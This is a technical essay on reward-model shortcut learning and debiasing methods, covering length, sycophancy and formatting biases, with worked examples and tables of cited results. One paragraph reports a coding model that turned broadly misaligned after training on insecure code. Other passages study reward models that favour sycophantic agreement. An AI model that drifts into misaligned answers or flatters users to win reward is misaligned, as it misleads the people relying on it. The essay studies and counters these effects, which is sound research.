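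Across 20 training sets, models needed fewer counterexamples when the true feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. In an artificial task where the two features were equally accessible, counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough. When the true feature was far harder to extract, the model still made errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

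Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also measured extractability by training a whole network, rather than a probe on frozen representations, to detect each feature. Their measure therefore partly captures how quickly a model can learn a feature during fine-tuning, which makes its correlation with feature use less surprising.

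The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive or negative text depending on a feature of the prompt, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The harder the true feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the policy needed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models, given two equally predictive features, typically favored the one that was easier to decode linearly before training.

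Length is probably an easier feature for a reward model to use than quality, whether or not the developer uses a product of experts, because quality is much harder to judge. But the first round of training also makes quality more accessible than it was in the pretrained backbone. A debiased reward model could therefore encode length more accessibly than an ordinary reward model and still be harder to mislead than a model that has learned nothing about quality.

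### Fine-tuning without the bias-only model

The earlier formulas show what happens when a developer fine-tunes the main model alone. Let P again be the share of pairs of one kind in which annotators preferred response a, and let m and s be the reward differences from the main and bias-only models. Under the ordinary loss, the average push on m is P − σ(m). The product of experts had been trained until σ(m + s) = P, so if the new annotators behave like the old ones, the first push is

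σ(m + s) − σ(m)

This has the same sign as s. Wherever the bias-only model favored the longer response, fine-tuning now pushes the main model to favor it too. The main model starts to learn the part of the prediction that the bias-only model supplied before it was discarded.

In the earlier worked example, where quality q and length l agree in 70% of pairs, the main model learns about 2q − 0.09l from annotators who follow 2q + l. When fine-tuning starts without the bias-only model, the loss gradient has magnitude 0.10 for the length coefficient and 0.01 for the quality coefficient. The model already rewards quality about correctly, so it has almost only length left to learn. Fully learning the annotators' preference for length would lower the average loss from 0.36 to 0.31.

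The final result depends on what the new annotators want. The table assumes that fine-tuning runs until the loss stops falling.

| First annotators | New annotators | Main model before | Main model after | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2q + l | 2q + l | 2q − 0.09l | 2q + l | 0.36 → 0.70 |
| 2q | 2q + l | 2q − 0.63l | 2q + l | 0.09 → 0.70 |
| 2q | 2q | 2q − 0.63l | 2q | 0.09 → 0.40 |

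In the first two rows, the shortcut returns in full. In the last row, neither group of annotators cared about length, and ordinary fine-tuning repairs the reward model by removing the length penalty that the product of experts had introduced. A developer who tracked only the correlation would mistake this repair for the return of the shortcut.

Keeping the bias-only model for later training would help only if the developer also refitted it. Suppose the bias-only model learned 1.09l from annotators who liked long answers, and the new annotators' preferences follow 2q. If it stays frozen, the main model will learn 2q − 1.09l, a heavy penalty on length. Refitting reduces the penalty to 0.63l, the same overcorrection as before.

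### How much debiasing survives full fine-tuning

In practice, fine-tuning usually stops long before it erases every trace of earlier training. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that some debiasing survives fine-tuning. They studied hate-speech classifiers, which often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". They trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on group names, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without the penalty.

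The table gives the total difference in false-positive rates across groups on a set of template sentences, so lower is better. Gab and Stormfront are datasets of posts from two websites.

| First dataset → second dataset | No first training | Ordinary first training | Debiased first training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → different posts from Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
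| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

Debiasing clearly had a lasting effect when both rounds used posts from the same source. When the source changed, most of the improvement over a model with no first training came from the additional training itself. Without the middle column, a reader would have attributed that improvement to debiasing.

Freezing the backbone did not reliably protect the debiasing. Training only the final layer gave a lower bias score than full fine-tuning in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab (7.8 against 12.2), but a higher one from Gab to Stormfront (8.2 against 6.9). Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so may rely on simple correlations instead. Retraining only the final layer is therefore not enough to predict the effect of full fine-tuning.

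They also offer a reason why debiasing can last. Their first round of training reduced both the model's reliance on group names and the gradient of that reliance, so later training changed that reliance only slowly. They propose that debiasing is more likely to last if training ends at a point where the gradients of the task loss and the debiasing penalty do not oppose each other. A product of experts does not generally end at such a point. As the calculation above shows, once the bias-only model is removed, the ordinary loss immediately pushes the main model toward relying on length.

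Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used three methods to debias language models for gender, then tracked two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa-large, over 5,500 steps of fine-tuning on each of three tasks. Bias rose on every task in both the debiased and the original models. Some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in fine-tuning.

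The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Kaneko and colleagues describe Jin and colleagues as arguing that fine-tuning does not affect debiased models, but Jin and colleagues claim only that part of the debiasing effect survives. Bias can rise during fine-tuning and still end up lower than it would have been without debiasing. Jin and colleagues debiased classifiers against the same shortcut that the later task would encourage, while Kaneko and colleagues debiased general-purpose language models before training them on any task. A product-of-experts reward model that is trained on more preference data is closer to the case Jin and colleagues studied.

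The amount of new data also matters. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a debiased BERT on between 100 and 10,000 examples. Smaller training sets gave lower bias scores, and the lowest were close to the debiased model's score before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a reward model on a small amount of new data may therefore do little harm, even if using a large amount would restore the shortcut.

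### New data can overwrite old biases

Fine-tuning can also remove a bias that a model inherited. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained an image model to classify gender so that it would have strong gender features. They then fine-tuned it to recognize 11 attributes, such as earrings and bags under the eyes, with 1,024 photographs for each. They compared it with models first trained to recognize attributes other than gender.

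The gender-trained model was more biased on four of the 11 attributes and no more biased on the other seven. Its disadvantage disappeared with more fine-tuning data, after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. This is some of the better evidence on whether an accessible feature does harm, because the models were fine-tuned on the same data and differed only in their earlier training.

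Changing the data had a larger effect. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the fine-tuning set, and the false-positive rates for women and men differed by 0.46. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share to 30%, the difference fell to 0.27 with no loss of performance. At 40%, it fell to 0.05 with a small loss. They used convolutional networks and small datasets, so the amounts of data don't transfer to reward models. But if fine-tuning data can overwrite an inherited bias, it can presumably overwrite inherited debiasing too.

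Fine-tuning on data that carry no information about a feature may leave that feature's weight unchanged. *LEVI* (2024) restates a theoretical result that if a linear model starts with a nonzero weight on a spurious feature, and the feature is absent from the fine-tuning data, the weight stays nonzero. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a set of new pairs in which both responses are equally long. If the representation were frozen and had a separate coordinate for length, length would cancel in the loss and its weight would not change. Such pairs would preserve successful debiasing, but also any leftover bias or length penalty.

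A developer could also restrict the weight updates. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a language model normally and find the dominant direction in which each weight matrix changed. They then restart from the original model and remove that direction from every gradient. The model keeps whatever it already encoded along that direction but cannot easily learn to rely on it more.

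A 32-billion-parameter coding model began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. The method eliminated these answers and preserved 98% of the model's performance on the coding task. It assumes that the unwanted signal dominates the change in weights. That might hold when a product-of-experts reward model is trained on more of the same biased pairs, since length would be most of what it had left to learn. It is less likely to hold in a new domain, where the model must also learn a lot about quality.

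### A test for reward models

A direct test would begin with four models built on the same pretrained backbone:

1. the backbone with a new score head and no preference training
2. an ordinary reward model trained on pairs whose labels favor length
3. an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, but with labels that depend only on quality
4. a product of experts trained on the length-favoring labels, with a bias-only model that sees only length

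Researchers would then train all four models on the same new pairs, without the bias-only model. As in the experiment proposed earlier, they could use math solutions and add a known length bonus to the labels. They should try both head retraining and full fine-tuning on each model, with between 100 and 10,000 pairs. They would again use matched rewrites to measure the effect of length.

The untrained backbone shows how quickly the new data would teach the shortcut to any model, but it is not a sufficient control because it must learn quality at the same time. Length is more useful to a model that cannot yet recognize quality. In the worked example, where annotators follow 2q + l, the initial push toward length is 0.25 for a model that starts from zero and 0.10 for the product-of-experts model. A debiased reward model could therefore pick up the shortcut more slowly than the untrained backbone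 even if its own representation made length easier to extract.

The third model is a fairer comparison because it has also learned to recognize quality and has had no reason to reward length. Length might still affect the two models' scores differently at the start, for example if the debiased model had learned to penalize it. Before full fine-tuning, the researchers could adjust only the two score heads, leaving the representations unchanged, until length had no average effect on the scores of matched rewrites.

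They would also measure the compression of length in every model before the new training. If the product-of-experts model had higher compression and relearned the shortcut from fewer pairs than the third model, that would support the worry about accessible features. If both relearned it equally fast, the new labels would matter more than the earlier debiasing. Repeating the experiment with no length bonus in the new labels would show whether fine-tuning also removes a length penalty. Each condition would need many random seeds because compression for gender varied widely between runs of the same method in the occupation experiment, with standard deviations of 1.2 for ordinary training and 2.4 for oversampling.

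## Can the feature be removed from the representation, and should it be?

If a reward model's last layer held no information about length, a new score head could not learn to use length. This is the main reason to use methods that act on hidden states instead of outputs. Several teams have tried such methods on reward models, but none has shown that the feature is gone. Removing it completely would also usually remove some of the model's information about quality.

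### Training against a length classifier

Li and colleagues call their method DIR. It adds a small classifier that tries to detect the bias from the last hidden states, and it trains the reward model to make that classifier fail. For length, each batch of training goes through four steps:

1. The backbone computes a representation for each response, and the method subtracts the rejected response's representation from the preferred one's. Call the difference Δh.
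2. The classifier, a network with two layers, learns to predict from Δh whether the preferred response is the longer one. Call that label b.
3. The classifier's predictions give an estimate of the mutual information between Δh and b. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent.
4. The reward model updates its weights to lower the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the estimate.

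The estimate is

average over pairs i of [log p(b_i | Δh_i) − average over pairs j of log p(b_j | Δh_i)]

where p is the classifier's probability. The first term is high when the classifier predicts a pair's own label well. The second shows how well the same prediction would fit labels drawn at random from the batch. Suppose the preferred response is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the pair contributes −0.11 + 1.20, or about 1.1. If it gives 0.5, the pair contributes zero.

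This quantity is an upper bound on the mutual information if the classifier is accurate. A classifier that always answered 0.5 would give an estimate of zero no matter what Δh contained. Li and colleagues therefore keep updating the classifier, with a learning rate 500 times the reward model's. (As printed, their loss has the wrong sign and would raise the estimate, but this is probably a typo.)

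### Why a clean representation is sufficient but not necessary

DIR relies on the data-processing inequality mentioned in the first section. The predicted preference cannot contain more information about length than the representations do, so if the representations contain none, neither does the score, at least on the same data.

It is not necessary, as the first section's toy model showed. Penalizing that model's representation would change a model whose score was already correct.

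The penalty can also push the model away from the correct score. In the worked example where quality and length agree 70% of the time, a representation that held only quality would still carry 0.12 bits about length, because good responses are usually long. To reduce this to zero, the model would have to make its information about quality less precise or offset it with length. Complete erasure is a stricter form of decorrelation and has the same flaw.

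### Results for length, sycophancy and formatting

Li and colleagues compared DIR with a product of experts only for length bias. Policies trained on DIR's score had higher length-controlled win rates than those trained on the product-of-experts score (19.7% against 11.4% for one starting policy and 5.5% against 3.3% for the other). Their averages over nine benchmarks were also higher, by 3.1 and 1.4 points respectively. The earlier caveats about this comparison still apply.

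Li and colleagues did not train a new probe on the trained model. But the score's correlation with length was 0.468, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model, so the representation must still carry information about length. Some of that information may be harmless, since DIR penalizes only differences within a pair, while the correlation is calculated across many prompts.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 had a much larger effect. The RM-Bench benchmark has an Easy split, where the better response has the more elaborate style, and a Hard split, where the worse response does. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on Hard and fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on Easy. It also dropped significantly on another benchmark, RewardBench. Li and colleagues call this setting an overcorrection.

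In one setting of the sycophancy experiment, 80% of training pairs had the phrase "Yes, you are right." added to one response, which was the preferred response in 70% of those pairs. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on unmodified test pairs to 79.7% on pairs with the phrase added to the worse response, while DIR's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

In another setting, the phrase appeared in 40% of training pairs, usually on the rejected response. DIR scored 87.4% on unmodified pairs but 93.9% when the worse response contained the phrase. A model that could not detect the phrase should do about equally well on both, so this one had probably learned to penalize it. The two test sets may contain different pairs, which could explain part of the gap.

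The formatting results are the clearest. Li and colleagues added training pairs, about 2% of the total, in which a response with bold text or a list was marked as better than the same response without it. The ordinary model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, near the ideal 50%. Deleting the biased pairs worked as well on this test (49.0% and 52.5%), but DIR was more accurate on all four parts of RewardBench.

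### Passing one classifier does not rule out another

Work on text classifiers shows why the classifier used in training is a poor test of whether a feature has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's representation, while the network was trained to make those predictions fail.

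The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0% to 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% for networks trained without an adversary. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all the information.

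An adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, so it can miss information that a new classifier could learn to detect once the representation is fixed. DIR's classifier has the same limitation. To test for erasure, a developer would have to freeze the reward model and train new probes, including nonlinear ones.

### Separating the latent variables

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* uses a different method, CARD, which learns a new representation and trains the reward model on only part of it. The theory assumes that two kinds of hidden variables generate each text. Spurious variables depend on an observed attribute S, such as whether a stock phrase is present, and the others are independent of S.

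CARD learns both kinds with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few random variables and then reconstructs the input from them. BERT compresses the input, and GPT-2 reconstructs it. The loss penalizes reconstruction error, deviation of the variables from an expected distribution, and any dependence between S and the variables meant to be free of it. A small network then learns the reward from those variables alone.

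The accompanying theorem guarantees that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the retained variables contain all the non-spurious information and nothing else. Its main conditions are that the text determines the hidden variables exactly and that changing S changes the distribution of every combination of variables that involves a spurious one.

The theorem is of little use for length because it defines the non-spurious variables as those independent of S. If S is length and better answers tend to be longer, quality is not independent of S, so the guarantee would apply to a representation that leaves out quality.

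A second theorem does not need S but requires several annotators. Each must care about every non-spurious variable, and no spurious variable can influence all of them. If every annotator liked long answers, length would count as a legitimate preference. The experiments test only the version with S.

In one experiment, the training data were shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The test sets varied this association, and the table gives the lowest accuracy on any of them. The bias measure is closer to zero when the model relies less on the concept.

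| Reward model trained on | Worst-case accuracy | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT representation | 0.31 | Not reported |
| All of the autoencoder's variables | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Spurious variables only | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Non-spurious variables only | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Discarding the spurious variables clearly reduced the bias. But most of the gain in accuracy, from 0.31 to 0.55, came with the autoencoder, before any variables were discarded. The paper does not report probing the retained variables for the concept, testing length, or comparing CARD with a product of experts.

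### Suppressing neurons after training

Other methods leave the reward model's weights alone and edit its activations as it scores a response. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used 500 examples to find neurons whose activations correlate with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the prompt. They then fixed each neuron's activation at its median value so that it could not vary between responses.

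They tested two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion), and used each to label preference data for training a Llama policy. Arrows point from the original model to the edited one.

| Measure | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons edited | 1.7% | 0.085% |
| RewardBench accuracy, better response shorter | 89.3% → 89.4% | 77.9% → 78.0% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, Hard split | 45.7% → 47.6% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
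| Longer response preferred in labeling | 54.9% → 51.7% | 63.2% → 63.4% |
| Policy's length-controlled win rate | 37.5% → 41.9% | 37.8% → 39.5% |

The policies improved, but there is little evidence that the edit reduced length bias. FsfairX favored longer responses as often as before, so something else probably explains its policy's higher win rate. A cruder correction, subtracting a fixed amount per character from the reward, raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% when the better response was shorter and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better response was longer. It also gave a higher length-controlled win rate (44.0%) than the edit, but a lower ordinary win rate.

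### Suppressing sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features have a recognizable meaning. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing dictionaries to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text.

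They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without, and found the 10 features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. During scoring, they set those features to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining features. They compared this with a simpler edit that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain responses. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, averaged over six 8-billion-parameter reward models.

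| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Sparse features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Both responses in the Normal split have the same style, so the small drop there suggests that the sparse edit only slightly reduced the models' ability to judge content.

Sun and colleagues attribute the simpler edit's failure to entanglement, meaning that the average difference mixes formatting with quality. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the edit subtracts the same vector from every response, formatted or not. In the last layer, that would change every score equally and leave rankings unchanged. In earlier layers, it can give plain responses representations unlike any that occurred in training. Null-space projection instead removes only as much of a direction as each response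 contains, and when Fein and colleagues used it for length, benchmark accuracy hardly changed.

Features also matter differently to different models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they had found in a Skywork model to the Tulu reward model, Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy. Features chosen for Tulu itself lowered its accuracy on Easy by only 5.5 points. Sun and colleagues did not apply their method to length.

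### The case for keeping the feature

A reward model sometimes needs information about a response's length. If a user asks for two sentences, a good reward model should score a two-page answer lower.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for a brief answer and half for a detailed one, and the better response is always the one whose length fits the request. Length then has no overall correlation with quality, but a model that could not detect length would do no better than chance. A model that could detect it might compare length with the request in its earlier layers and pass on only whether they match. Across all prompts, a match is equally common among long and short responses, so a probe for length would fail on the last layer even though every score depends on length.

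Erasing length from the last layer is therefore compatible with following such requests, as long as the model makes the comparison in an earlier layer. Suppressing length in early layers is riskier because the model uses it to make the comparison. Shinoda and colleagues found most of their bias-related neurons in early layers, and Sun and colleagues edited only the first ten layers.

Removing a feature can also make a classifier less accurate, as Joshi and colleagues found when they removed word overlap. They needed about 300 rounds of removal to substantially reduce a probe's accuracy on overlap, so the feature was spread widely through the representation.

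Biases can also be entangled with each other. When Li and colleagues penalized length and sycophancy together, the correlation with length was lower than in an ordinary reward model but higher than when they penalized length alone. Adding the sycophancy penalty undid between a quarter and just over a third of the reduction.

### What removal protects against

The best reply to these objections concerns head retraining. For any linear head with weights w, the covariance between its score and length is

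cov(w·h, length) = w·cov(h, length)

If no coordinate of h has any covariance with length, every linear head produces a score uncorrelated with length on that data. This would hold even if the developer fit a new linear head to annotators who prefer long answers. A product of experts does not provide that protection. In Orgad and colleagues' occupation classifiers, substantial bias returned when the heads were retrained.

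The protection applies only to data similar to what the developer used to check the representation. It also requires that the feature is actually gone, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a new head could restore the length bias in DIR.

Removal gives no such protection against full fine-tuning, which can teach the backbone to compute length from the text again. Suppose the last layer holds only quality q, the head gives it a weight of 2, and new annotators follow 2q + l, where l shows which response is longer. The backbone can start adding length to the quality coordinate, turning q into q + κl and the score into 2q + 2κl. In the worked example where q and l agree 70% of the time, the initial push on the length term is 0.10, the same as for the product-of-experts model in the previous section. Training raises κ until it reaches 0.5 and the score is 2q + l, the same result as before.

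DIR penalizes only the last layer, so earlier layers can still encode length. Fine-tuning would only have to pass that information to the last layer rather than teach the backbone to measure length from scratch. Edits made during scoring are even easier to undo. They leave the original weights in place, so the bias returns when someone uses the model without the edit.

### Comparison with a product of experts

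| Method | Guarantee | Information about the bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Score free of the feature if the bias-only model is frozen and well fitted, and the feature is independent of everything else given the label | The feature itself, or a weak model expected to find it | 10% more training time |
| DIR | Score independent of the feature on the training data if the true mutual information reaches zero | A label for each pair, such as which response is longer | 33% more training time |
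| CARD | Retains exactly what is independent of the attribute, under the theorem's assumptions | An attribute with at least two values, or several suitably different annotators | Training an autoencoder first |
| Neuron suppression | None | A measure of each feature and 500 labeled preference pairs | 100 trials to choose the neurons, no retraining |
| Sparse-feature suppression | None | 500 pairs that differ only in the feature | A suitable dictionary and extra computation for every score |

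In Li and colleagues' experiments, training took 50 minutes for an ordinary reward model, 55 for a product of experts and 67 for DIR. Memory use was almost the same for all three.

A program can produce DIR's length labels by counting tokens, but labeling sycophancy in real conversations would require human or model judgments. Shen and colleagues' joint method needs no such labels, but its bias-only model may learn more than length.

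Removing a feature makes the most sense when no user would ever ask for it and the developer plans to freeze the representation and train new heads on it. Length is a poor candidate because users do ask for longer or shorter answers, so a stock phrase or stray punctuation is a better choice. A developer who plans to fine-tune every weight gains more from keeping some correction active throughout training, either DIR's penalty or a bias-only model refitted to the new data, than from removing the feature beforehand.
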